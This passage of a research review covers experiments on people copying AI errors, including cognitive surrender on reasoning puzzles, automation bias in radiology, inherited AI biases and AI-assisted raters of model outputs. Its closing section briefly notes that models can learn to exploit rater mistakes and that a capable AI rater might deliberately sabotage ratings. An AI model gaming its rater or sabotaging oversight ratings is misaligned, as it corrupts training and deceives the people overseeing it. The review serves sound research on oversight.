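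Now suppose the person has worked with the AI for so long that they state 80% confidence on everything. Every question is then a tie, so a coin toss decides each answer. On average, the team gets 42.5 familiar questions and 35 unfamiliar ones right, for a total of 77.5. That is fewer than the AI gets right alone, although neither the person nor the AI has become less accurate.

If the person's confidence moves only halfway, to 85% and 70%, the rule still makes the same choices, so a partial shift can be harmless. Li and colleagues measured changes in average confidence, so their results do not show how often confidence moved far enough to change whose answer the rule picked. In the groups that used this rule, people with higher calibration error ended up with less accurate teams (a correlation of −0.43). But people who are less accurate themselves would tend to have both higher calibration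 error and less accurate teams, so this does not show that the shift in confidence made the teams worse.

The same problem affects people who make the comparison themselves. Ma and colleagues trained participants to side with whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI, which works only if the two confidence levels carry separate information. They carry less of it when people report their confidence after seeing the AI's answer. When the AI acted as an adviser, people's average confidence was 7.9 points away from the AI's for their first answers and only 3.0 points away for their final ones. A system that compares confidence should therefore record the person's before showing the AI's. Feedback on people's own accuracy might also help stop their confidence from moving toward the AI's.

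### Does AI separate performance from self-knowledge?

Koch (2026) proposes a broader explanation in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review of research on AI and self-assessment. In Koch's model, AI improves what people produce far more than what they understand. People then judge themselves by what they have produced, so they rate their ability higher while their calibration stagnates or gets worse. Koch calls this "metacognitive decoupling".

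Koch cites a field experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with 994 students. Access to a GPT-4 chatbot raised students' performance by 48% during practice, but when they later worked without it, they did 17% worse than students who had never had it. A version of the chatbot designed to protect learning largely avoided this harm.

The evidence that AI leaves people's calibration unchanged is stronger than the evidence that AI worsens it. In his review, Koch describes the gap between people's actual and estimated scores as widening with AI, but in the second ChatGPT experiment the gap was the same size with and without AI. Koch also treats it as well established that an AI's confidence spreads to people, a stronger claim than the experiment by Li and colleagues supports. He relies on a study by He and colleagues for the claim that people who overrate themselves reject good advice, but the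 way that study grouped participants could have produced much of this pattern.

No experiment in the review directly tests the central step, that people judge their own ability by what they produce with AI. The closest is a study by Mark Steyvers and colleagues, which measured 301 participants' confidence in a language model's answers rather than in themselves. Longer explanations from the model raised that confidence without helping participants tell right answers from wrong ones. The first ChatGPT experiment offers some evidence against the central step. Before they started, participants expected to solve 11.6 of the 20 problems without AI, and they gave the same estimate after working through all 20 with ChatGPT.

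## Reasoning puzzles answered with a chatbot that is sometimes wrong

In experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, people who solved logic problems with ChatGPT may have copied its errors, but the experiments could not show how many of those errors people would have made alone. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, avoided this problem by making a chatbot right or wrong at random. When the chatbot was wrong, people who had it did worse than people without one.

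### The puzzles and the chatbot

Shaw and Nave ran three preregistered experiments, fixing their hypotheses and methods in advance. In total, 1,372 participants gave 9,593 answers. Each person tried seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the solver must find the price of the ball.

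Most people quickly guess that the ball costs 10 cents, according to CUHK Business School. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20, so anyone who thinks to check the guess can rule it out by adding the two prices. If the ball costs *x*, the bat costs *x* + 1.00, so 2*x* + 1.00 = 1.10 and the ball costs five cents.

Each puzzle appeared beside a chat window connected to GPT-4o, which people could use as much as they liked or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation in both cases. For the bat-and-ball puzzle, the tempting wrong answer would be 10 cents. In the first experiment, 238 people had the chatbot and 121 did not. In the other two experiments, everyone had the chatbot for six puzzles and solved one without it.

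### Why random errors are strong evidence

The chatbot's errors were random, so the puzzles it got wrong were on average no harder than the others, and the people who faced them were no less able. Any difference in accuracy must therefore come from the chatbot's answers, rather than from hard puzzles that a person and an AI would both get wrong.

People had to open the chat before they could see the chatbot's answer, so their decisions about when to use it do not bias this comparison. In the first experiment, they opened it on 54.4% of the puzzles where the chatbot was right and 52.8% of those where it was wrong. The group without a chatbot is the baseline.

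| First experiment | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

Accuracy was 25 points above the baseline when the chatbot was right and 14 points below it when the chatbot was wrong (Shaw and Nave report a loss of 15). The loss is clear evidence that participants repeated the chatbot's errors.

These figures include puzzles on which people never opened the chat. When they opened it, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. The 79.8% overstates copying because people would have given some of the same wrong answers anyway. People without a chatbot got 54% of the puzzles wrong, and wrong answers to such puzzles are usually the tempting one. The number of right answers lost is a better measure. People without a chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles, and the results imply that people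 with one solved about 45% of those on which they left the chat closed. They would therefore probably have solved about 46% of the others without help. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they solved at most 20%, so they missed more than half of the puzzles they would otherwise have solved.

The experiment also left plenty of room for complementarity. The chatbot was right about half the time, and its errors were independent of people's. Out of 100 puzzles, an oracle that chose the right answer whenever either the person or the chatbot had it would solve about 73: the 50 the chatbot had right, plus about 23 that only the person would have solved. People with the chatbot solved about 51, barely more than the chatbot alone.

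People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers, rating their confidence at 77.0 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 65.3 for people without it. That is a gap of nearly 12 points, although they were only about five points more accurate. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not detectably less confident. This fits the evidence that people's confidence can follow an AI's, although here people saw a confident explanation instead of a numerical confidence rating.

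### Time pressure, pay and feedback

In the second experiment, 228 of the 485 participants had 30 seconds for each puzzle. On the puzzle they answered alone, they were right 32.6% of the time, compared with 46.9% for people without a deadline. But the deadline did not make people noticeably more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers. They followed 72.3% of them with the deadline and 74.6% without it.

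Shaw and Nave looked separately at people who opened the chat at least twice. Under time pressure, they solved 71.3% of the puzzles when the chatbot was right, far more than people working alone without a deadline, and 12.1% when it was wrong. These people chose to use the chatbot, so they may differ from the rest in other ways.

In the third experiment, just over half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right.

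| Third experiment | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Puzzles solved when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Puzzles solved when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Consulted wrong answers that people overruled | 20.0% | 42.3% |

People who received pay and feedback overruled the chatbot's errors twice as often as people who did not. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, 92.2% compared with 87.6%. Shaw and Nave conclude that pay and feedback reduced uncritical copying but did not eliminate it.

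The first row of the table suggests another explanation. Pay and feedback also made people much better at solving puzzles alone, and someone who can solve a puzzle is less likely to accept a tempting wrong answer from any source. Compared with working alone, using a wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by 11.7 points without pay and feedback and by 18.7 points with them. Both groups therefore lost a little under 30% of the puzzles they would have solved. The baseline is imprecise because each person attempted only one puzzle alone, and the difference between the two losses could be chance. But after accounting for people's own improvement, these figures provide no evidence that they became less prone to repeat the chatbot's errors. The training by Ma and colleagues is hard to interpret for the same reason, since it improved people's first answers as well as their calibration.

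The experiment also cannot separate the effect of pay from that of feedback, because participants got both or neither. They might have learned from feedback alone that the first answer that comes to mind is often wrong, or that the chatbot was unreliable.

### Who copied most

Across the experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to copy its errors. The odds of following a wrong answer, instead of overruling it and solving the puzzle, were 4.4 times as high for each additional standard deviation of trust. They were 63% lower for each additional standard deviation of fluid intelligence, measured with a two-minute reasoning test, and 54% lower for each additional standard deviation of need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking.

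People answered the trust questions after the puzzles, so their experience with the chatbot may have affected how much trust they reported. The result for intelligence is partly expected, since people who reason well would give the tempting answer less often even without a chatbot.

### Is it "cognitive surrender"?

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour cognitive surrender, which they define as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, so that it replaces one's own intuition and reasoning. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands part of a task to a tool, such as a calculator, but still thinks about the result. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised the theory that people have a fast, intuitive way of thinking (System 1) and a slow, deliberate one (System 2), to which Shaw and Nave add AI as System 3.

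Copying an error does not show that someone was careless, because following a usually reliable source can be reasonable. Participants knew that they had access to ChatGPT, but Shaw explains in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026) that they did not know the researchers controlled whether its answers were right. PsyPost reports that ChatGPT-4 outperforms people on puzzles of this kind, so participants had good reason to expect far fewer wrong answers than the 50% they received.

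Effort is another reason to follow an AI. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model a person who can either accept an AI's answer or work out their own. A right answer earns a reward, a wrong one brings a penalty, and working it out costs effort. If *P*<sub>AI</sub> and *P*<sub>self</sub> are the chances that the AI and the person are right, accepting the AI's answer is the better choice when

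$$P_{\text{AI}}\;\ge\;P_{\text{self}}-\frac{\text{effort}}{\text{reward}+\text{penalty}}$$

Suppose a right answer earns 10 cents, a wrong one costs 10 cents, and the person would pay 4 cents to avoid the effort. The last term is then 4/20, or 0.2. Someone who would be right 90% of the time alone should still accept the answers of any AI that is right at least 70% of the time. Doubling the reward and the penalty raises that threshold to 80%. A rational person can therefore copy errors they could have avoided, and will do so more often when less is at stake.

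A participant who expected to solve half of the puzzles alone and thought the chatbot would solve 90% had reason to follow it even if thinking took no effort. Shaw and Nave accept this point in general, writing that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational". But the formula leaves out the option of checking the chatbot's answer, which can be much easier than solving the puzzle. A person who tested the chatbot's 10 cents against the total price would have caught the error in seconds.

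The participants who got feedback could learn that the chatbot was unreliable, yet they still followed 58% of its wrong answers. They had little to learn from, though, because someone who opened the chat on half of the six available puzzles would have seen only one or two errors.

The experiments also did not measure how much people thought. When someone consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, Shaw and Nave count following its answer as surrender (73% of cases across the experiments) and correctly overruling it as offloading (20%). In the remaining 7%, the person rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the puzzle wrong. Someone who worked on the bat-and-ball puzzle, arrived at 10 cents and then had the chatbot confirm that answer would count as surrendering. So the experiments show convincingly that people repeated the chatbot's errors, but not that they did so without thinking.

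### Wrong advice in place of "I don't know"

People in these experiments had to give an answer, but in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) let participants decline. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong.

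In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, while those who could ask an AI for advice declined 6% and 3%. In the other three, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The third of these showed the AI's advice automatically instead of on request.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
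|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (automatic advice) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 (automatic advice) | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

When no money was at stake, people's share of right answers fell by more than half with the AI. It would not have fallen if they had used the AI only when they would otherwise have said "I don't know", so many of them must have given up answers they would have got right. They were also far more confident with the AI. In experiment 2, where the researchers asked about confidence, it averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it when no money was at stake.

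Under this payment rule, people should decline whenever they think they are more likely to be wrong than right. In experiment 3, the average participant without AI gave slightly more wrong answers than right ones and would have lost about 3 cents over the six questions. With AI, 76% of answers were wrong, and the average participant would have lost about 36 cents.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but participants had no way of knowing that. They were never given the model's name, and when the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, those models were often right on five of the six. People used to such chatbots could reasonably have expected good answers. The results therefore show how strongly an available answer affects people, but not that it makes them irrational.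 Marcoccia and colleagues also note that nobody has tested whether people would decline more or less often if the AI were usually right.

### Whether pay reduces copying

Having money at stake made people more careful with the AI in the film experiments. In experiment 3, they asked for its advice on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 when no money was at stake. Access to the AI lowered the share of right answers by 11 points with money at stake and 17 without. In experiment 4, it lowered the share by 13 points with money and 20 without. Money did not make people without AI more accurate in either experiment, so better unaided answers cannot explain the improvement, whereas they might in the puzzle experiment. The film experiments therefore give stronger evidence that pay reduces error mirroring, although most of the harm remained.

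Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, found no such benefit from a bonus. They asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors. Each person saw ten tables, but only the last seven, which contained four wrong figures, counted towards the results. Half of the participants could win £0.75 if their accuracy was in the top 10%, but the bonus had no meaningful effect on accuracy or on how many wrong figures people accepted.

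| Experiment | Task | Payment | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave | Puzzles that people can solve or check by thinking | 20 cents and a lottery entry per right answer, with feedback | People overruled 42% of consulted wrong answers, compared with 20% |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Film details that people either remember or don't | 10 cents gained or lost per answer | People with AI gave 5 to 7 points more right answers |
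| Beck and colleagues | Figures to check against a table and a set of rules | £0.75 for the most accurate 10% | No meaningful effect |

The payments differ in structure as well as size. In the first two experiments, every right answer earned money. In the emissions task, one more correct judgement earned nothing unless it lifted a participant into the top 10%, and the bonus was worth an average of 7.5 pence per participant for the whole task. Beck and colleagues suggest that the bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach. In the formula, it added very little to the reward for a right answer.

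They also suggest that people were already trying hard and that the task was too difficult for extra effort to help. The pattern of errors supports this, since people caught 82% of the figures with a mistyped digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke a rule about which emissions to count. Money cannot help people apply a rule they do not understand, whereas in the film task people who did not know the answer could avoid a loss by declining.

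In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), human raters checked an AI model's work. A bonus for accuracy raised the accuracy of raters without AI assistance from 61.4% to 67.1% on items where the model was wrong. It did not reduce over-reliance among raters who had an AI assistant. Similarly, in the puzzle experiment, pay and feedback improved people's own work more clearly than their resistance to the AI's errors.

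Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so they cannot show how many of the accepted errors people would have made alone. They found that people with favourable attitudes to AI accepted more wrong figures. They had measured those attitudes a week earlier for 1,230 of the participants, so this is better evidence than the trust scores that Shaw and Nave collected after their puzzles.

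### Making disagreement cheaper or more rewarding

To reject one of the AI's figures, half of the participants in the emissions task only had to mark it as wrong, while the other half also had to type the right one. The extra typing led people to make fewer corrections and accept more wrong figures. But they also rejected fewer right figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. This difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for people's characteristics. Typing may have discouraged both careless and justified objections, or looking for the right figure may have shown some people that the AI's was correct. Beck and colleagues recommend that one group flag errors and another correct them where missed errors matter most.

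Holstein and colleagues tried paying people extra to classify pictures themselves instead of accepting an AI's answers. They gave 180 participants five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted pictures. For each picture, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then chose whether to accept the answer or classify the picture themselves. One group earned 6 pence for any right answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus a 3 pence bonus if they classified the picture themselves. A third also earned 3 pence, but could get a 6 pence bonus only on pictures where the AI's confidence was low.

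| Payment | AI answers accepted without trying | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on pictures where people usually beat the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 51% | 64.3% | 49.9% |
| Bonus on every picture | 13% | 63.2% | 48.2% |
| Bonus only when the AI was unsure | 20% | 65.3% | 57.3% |

Both bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer outright, but only the targeted one made them more accurate, and only by one point overall. With a bonus on every picture, many people chose to classify the picture themselves and then entered the AI's answer anyway, at a rate of 45% compared with 17% without a bonus. Some must have agreed with the AI after looking for themselves, but others admitted they did it for the money.

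## Medical judgements that repeat a faulty AI's errors

Radiologists can repeat an AI's errors even on the kind of image they read in their work. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists thought they were seeing an AI system's suggested ratings, but the system was simulated. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave it credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

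| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

### How far experience protects radiologists

Experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy when the AI was right. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they still misrated more than half of those mammograms.

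The AI alone was right on 28 of the 40 test mammograms, or 70%. If the middle column of the table applies to those 28, inexperienced radiologists got about 62% of the 40 right and very experienced ones about 71%. All three groups also misrated nearly a fifth of the mammograms on which the AI was right, so its wrong suggestions were only part of the problem.

Dratsch and colleagues did not measure how the radiologists would have done without AI, a limitation they acknowledge, according to Diagnostic Imaging. The gap between 79.7% and 19.8% may therefore include errors the radiologists would have made anyway. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, also cautions against applying the figures directly to practice.

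Without a baseline, it is hard to tell whether experienced radiologists resisted the AI's errors or were simply better at rating mammograms. Suppose that on the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, very experienced radiologists would have scored 80% without the AI and inexperienced ones 35%. The AI would then have reduced both groups' correct answers by about 43%, and experience would not have made radiologists more resistant. Such a large difference in skill seems unlikely, so experience probably helped them resist the errors, but the experiment cannot show how much.

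A 2025 study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, does have a baseline, since its nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on 20 brain scans both with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable when they worked alone and only 23% with the AI. Moderately experienced readers went from 60% to 47%, and very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Since the three groups did about equally well alone, this is better evidence that experience protects against copying the AI's errors. However, each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

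Faulty software can also harm skilled readers more, because they get more answers right without it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites a study by Povyakalo and colleagues of older software for detecting cancer. The software raised the share of cancers found by the least skilled readers by 1.6 percentage points, but lowered it by 14.5 points for the six most skilled. The paper also cites an experiment in which inaccurate advice made clinicians less accurate whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. Clinicians who repeat an AI's errors may therefore be partly responding to advice in general.

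Radiologists may search an image less carefully when the AI finds nothing. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study. When the AI missed a cancer, the median share of cancers that radiologists detected fell from 71% to 39%, and they spent less time looking at the images.

Dratsch told RSNA that copying could be reduced by showing users the probability of each output, teaching them how the system reaches its outputs, and making them feel more accountable for their decisions. Showing probabilities is unlikely to be enough, because the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment saw the AI's probabilities and still combined them badly with their own judgement.

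### Errors that continue after the AI is gone

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people keep making an AI's errors once they work without it. If people only copied the AI's answers, these errors would stop.

Participants classified images of tissue as positive or negative for an invented disease. Each image contained 2,500 cells, some dark and some light, and the more common colour determined the right answer. Mostly dark images were positive for half the participants and negative for the other half. Everyone practised first and had to classify at least five of six images correctly to continue.

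In the main task, one group saw a simulated AI's label above each sample and a comparison group saw only the sample. The AI labelled 50 of the 60 samples correctly and mislabelled the ten with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. None of these appeared among the first ten samples, so participants could come to trust the AI before it made a mistake.

Vicente and Matute first ran this experiment with psychology students. In a second experiment, with online participants, both groups then classified 25 more samples without AI. In a third, everyone classified 40 samples with the AI and 40 without it, some starting with the AI and others without it. In *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning* (2025), Vicente, Matute and colleagues repeated the second design with medical students. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of sample that the AI always got wrong.

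| Experiment | People | Errors with the AI | Errors after the AI was gone | Errors by people who had not used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology students | 169 | 22% | Not tested | 7% |
| Online, second experiment | 199 | 35% | 18% | 6%, then 5% |
| Online, third experiment | 197 | 37% | 33% | 7% |
| Medical students | 86 | 35% | 26% | 1%, then 1% |

The comparison groups did the task well without the AI, so most of the errors in the AI groups were clearly repeats of the AI's own. People kept making many of these errors after the AI was removed. In the second experiment, the AI added 29 points to the error rate while people were using it, and 13 of those points remained afterwards. In the third, it added 30 points, and 26 remained. These are averages, and people varied widely in how often they followed the AI's wrong labels, from often to hardly at all.

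In the third experiment, people who first did the task alone still repeated the AI's errors, although Vicente and Matute had expected them to resist. They misclassified only 7% of the samples that the AI gets wrong when they worked alone, but 37% with the AI, the same as people who had the AI from the start. Nobody had told them how well they did alone, so they may not have known that their own judgement was better than the AI's on these samples.

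The experiments with medical students do not establish whether novices are more vulnerable than experts, because there was no expert group and counting colours requires no medical knowledge. While the AI was on, the students made the targeted error about as often as the online participants did. Their medical training evidently did not protect them, although Vicente and colleagues had thought they might feel more responsible and take more care.

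The students may also have learned something useful from the AI. After it was removed, those who had used it made almost no errors on the other clear-cut samples, compared with 2% for the comparison group. But this difference is tiny, and the researchers' test assumes that every answer is independent even though each student gave many. The lasting harm on the targeted samples is far larger and does not depend on that assumption.

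### Copying an answer or learning a wrong rule

People can repeat an AI's error because they copy the answer in front of them or because they have learned a wrong rule from the AI. Those who have learned the rule keep applying it after the AI is turned off. The tissue task can distinguish copying from learning because the AI's errors followed a simple pattern.

In one version, a sample is positive if more than half of its cells are dark. The AI called samples positive at 40% dark cells but negative at 30%, as if its cutoff were about 35% instead of 50%. The table shows the judgements expected from people working without the AI if they had only been copying it, and if they had learned its cutoff.

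| Dark cells | Right answer | AI's label | Someone who only copied | Someone who learned a 35% cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Negative | Negative | Negative | Negative |
| 40% | Negative | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| 50% | None | Never shown | Either | Positive |
| 60% | Positive | Positive | Positive | Positive |

Samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells have no right answer under the original rule, and the AI had never labelled one. In the second experiment, people who had used the AI put 58% of these samples in the category that fits its error, against 43% in the comparison group. In the third, the figures were 74% and 53%, and among medical students they were 76% and 39%. People had therefore extended the AI's error to samples it had never labelled, which copying alone cannot explain.

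Vicente and Matute also consider whether people were slow to start paying attention again after relying on the AI. General carelessness should have caused errors on other samples too, but people made very few of those. The pattern of errors fits a learned rule better, although some people may also have been slow to readjust.

It may have been reasonable for the medical students to learn from the AI. They had read that it was developed to help doctors detect the disease early, and after practice nobody received feedback that would expose its mistakes. They could therefore have suspected that its answers reflected an exception to the rule. A doctor in training could make the same inference about a real system, with no simple colour count to check it against.

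Other researchers have found similar lasting effects. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that people who repeatedly interact with biased AI systems become more biased themselves. The effect appeared in several kinds of task and with a widely used image generator.

### When warnings work

One possible remedy is to tell people that the AI makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested this in three experiments with the tissue task. The first split 175 students into three groups. One group learned that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and the third learned nothing about its accuracy. The true error rate was 17%. In the other two experiments, online participants read either a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes, or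 no warning. The third experiment also had a group that read the warning but never used the AI.

| Experiment | Information about the AI | Targeted errors with the AI | Targeted errors after it was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | None | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | None | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
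| 3 | None | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, never used the AI | 4% | 6% |

In the first experiment, people who read "20% wrong" made significantly fewer errors than those given no information, but only in the second half of the AI phase. By then, the group without information had begun to follow the AI's wrong labels more often, while the warned group had stayed cautious. Vicente and Matute recommend stating how often an AI is wrong rather than how often it is right. The "20% wrong" group did make fewer errors on average than the "80% correct" group, but that difference could be due to chance.

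The general warning roughly halved errors in the second experiment, both while people used the AI and afterwards. In the third, it made no significant difference while people used the AI. Vicente and Matute conclude that it still protected them afterwards, because unwarned people made significantly more errors than people who had never used the AI, and warned people did not. But the difference between warned and unwarned people was not significant. The two experiments used nearly identical procedures, so it is unclear why the warning worked so much better in the second.

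Warnings also did not clearly stop people from repeating the AI's error in new cases. In the first two experiments, warned and unwarned people gave much the same classifications to samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells. In the third, both groups that had used the AI favoured the category that fits its error more than the group that had not used it.

One reason for these modest results may be that most people already knew the AI made mistakes. In the third experiment, 81% of unwarned participants said they had noticed errors, and this group estimated the AI's error rate at 19% on average. In the first experiment, the students who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy estimated its error rate better than the other two groups, but they copied its errors the most. Knowing how often an AI is wrong does not help people much unless they can also tell which of its answers are wrong.

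The warnings in these experiments did not make people reject good advice, but the task was so easy that someone who ignored a correct label would usually give the right answer anyway. On a harder task, a warning strong enough to prevent copying could cause more errors than it prevents by making people reject good advice.

### Nurses with good and misleading predictions

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods tested a more realistic medical decision, in which the AI's usefulness varied from case to case. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten patients and rated their concern for each from 0 to 10. All participants saw the patients' vital signs and laboratory results. They worked under four conditions: no AI, an AI prediction of the percentage chance that the patient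 would need emergency care, AI notes highlighting relevant data, and both the prediction and the notes.

AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Good performance meant more concern for patients who had an emergency and less for those who did not.

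Performance can fall by more than 100% because the researchers measured how much more concerned participants were about emergencies than about other cases. Suppose that without AI, nurses rate their concern at an average of 7 for emergencies and 3 for other patients, a gap of 4 points. If they do 60% better, the gap grows to 6.4 points. If they do 100% worse, it disappears. If they do 120% worse, it becomes −0.8, which means they are slightly more concerned about the patients who are not in danger.

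The AI struggled with some cases that nurses handled easily on their own. On those cases, its misleading predictions led nurses to mistake emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa. This comparison with unaided work is strong evidence that the nurses repeated the AI's errors. It also shows a missed chance for complementarity, since the nurses could have corrected the AI on these cases.

Explanations did little to help. Shown alone, the AI's notes affected participants less than its predictions did, and adding the notes to the predictions made no significant difference. Participants followed misleading predictions even when the highlighted data did not support them. Rayo told Ohio State University that the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, overwhelmed any effect of the notes.

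Further analyses suggest that participants could not reliably recognise when a prediction was wrong. The researchers argue that the AI changed how nurses thought about the patients, and do not think that participants were lazy or had consciously left the decision to the AI. In the eye-tracking study, by contrast, radiologists looked less at the images. Predictions might have both effects, reducing how much people look in one task and changing how they interpret what they see in another.

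These percentages describe the best and worst predictions, so they do not show whether the AI helped or harmed participants overall. The middles of the two ranges, a gain of 60% and a loss of 108%, allow a rough estimate. If every prediction were either that helpful or that harmful, the AI would improve average performance as long as fewer than about 36% of them were misleading. An average gain could still hide missed emergencies, so Morey, Rayo and Woods want developers to test people and AI together on cases where the AI does well, poorly and in between. The experiment included only 12 licensed nurses, so it provides little evidence on whether professional experience would reduce the harm.

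### A large screening trial in which AI helped

The best evidence that AI can help in practice comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with AI or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. According to Lund University, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious findings for them.

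| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are those that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Screening with AI also detected more cancers, and that increase was statistically significant. It did not raise more false alarms, and radiologists had less reading to do.

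This result is much better than the experiments with planted errors would suggest, and it is a more useful guide to how a mostly accurate AI affects real screening. Dratsch and colleagues made their AI wrong on 30% of the test mammograms to see how radiologists would respond. An AI that is wrong less often gives radiologists fewer errors to copy, so its benefits can easily outweigh the harm.

The trial meets the weaker standard for complementarity, since screening was more accurate with AI than without it. It could not test the strict standard, because no group of women had their mammograms read by the AI alone. The AI alone might have detected more or fewer cancers than the radiologists who used it. Some of the benefit may also have come from how the AI assigned mammograms to one or two radiologists, rather than from the radiologists' use of its marks.

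The overall gain doesn't rule out error mirroring either. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 women have cancer and the AI fails to mark 100 of the cancers. Without AI, radiologists would find 60 of those 100 and 678 of the other 900, for a total of 738. With AI, they find only 30 of the 100, because they search less carefully when the AI marks nothing, but 775 of the other 900. The total rises to 805, close to the trial's actual result, although radiologists have missed 30 cancers they would have found alone. The trial's results would look the same with or without such losses.

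Cancers that radiologists missed because of the AI would often have appeared later as interval cancers, but interval cancers did not become more common with AI. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so a large net increase in missed cancers is unlikely, even if radiologists copied some of the AI's errors.

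## Raters who check AI models' work with AI help

AI developers pay people to judge whether their models' answers are accurate, helpful and safe, and use the ratings to train and test models. Models now write answers so long and complex that raters struggle to judge them, so developers give raters AI help or let an AI do the rating. When raters repeat the errors of the AI helping them, those errors can enter the training of the model they are checking, and so can spread further than an AI's error repeated by a radiologist, which affects one patient.

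### Why developers want human judgements that differ from the AI's

An AI rater is fast and often more accurate than a person. But training pushes a model towards whatever earns high ratings, including answers that exploit its rater's mistakes. If the rater is an AI that overlooks a certain kind of error, training can make that error more common. A person and an AI rating together are harder to exploit if they make different mistakes. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Rishub Jain, Sophie Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind add that a very capable AI rater might deliberately sabotage its ratings. They also point out that people are by definition the better judges of what people want.

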